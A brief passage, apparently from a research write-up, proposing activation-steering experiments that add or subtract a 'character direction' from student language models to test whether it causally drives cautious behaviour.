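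Similarity alone doesn't show that a direction controls behaviour. To test this, researchers should add A's character direction to the neutral student trained on human-written documents and check whether that student becomes more cautious, then add the authorship direction for comparison. They should also subtract A's character direction from both A's and B's target students. If caution falls in both, the direction accounts for some of the caution even in a student that never trained on A's prose. If it falls only in A's student, the direction may be specific to A's corpus.
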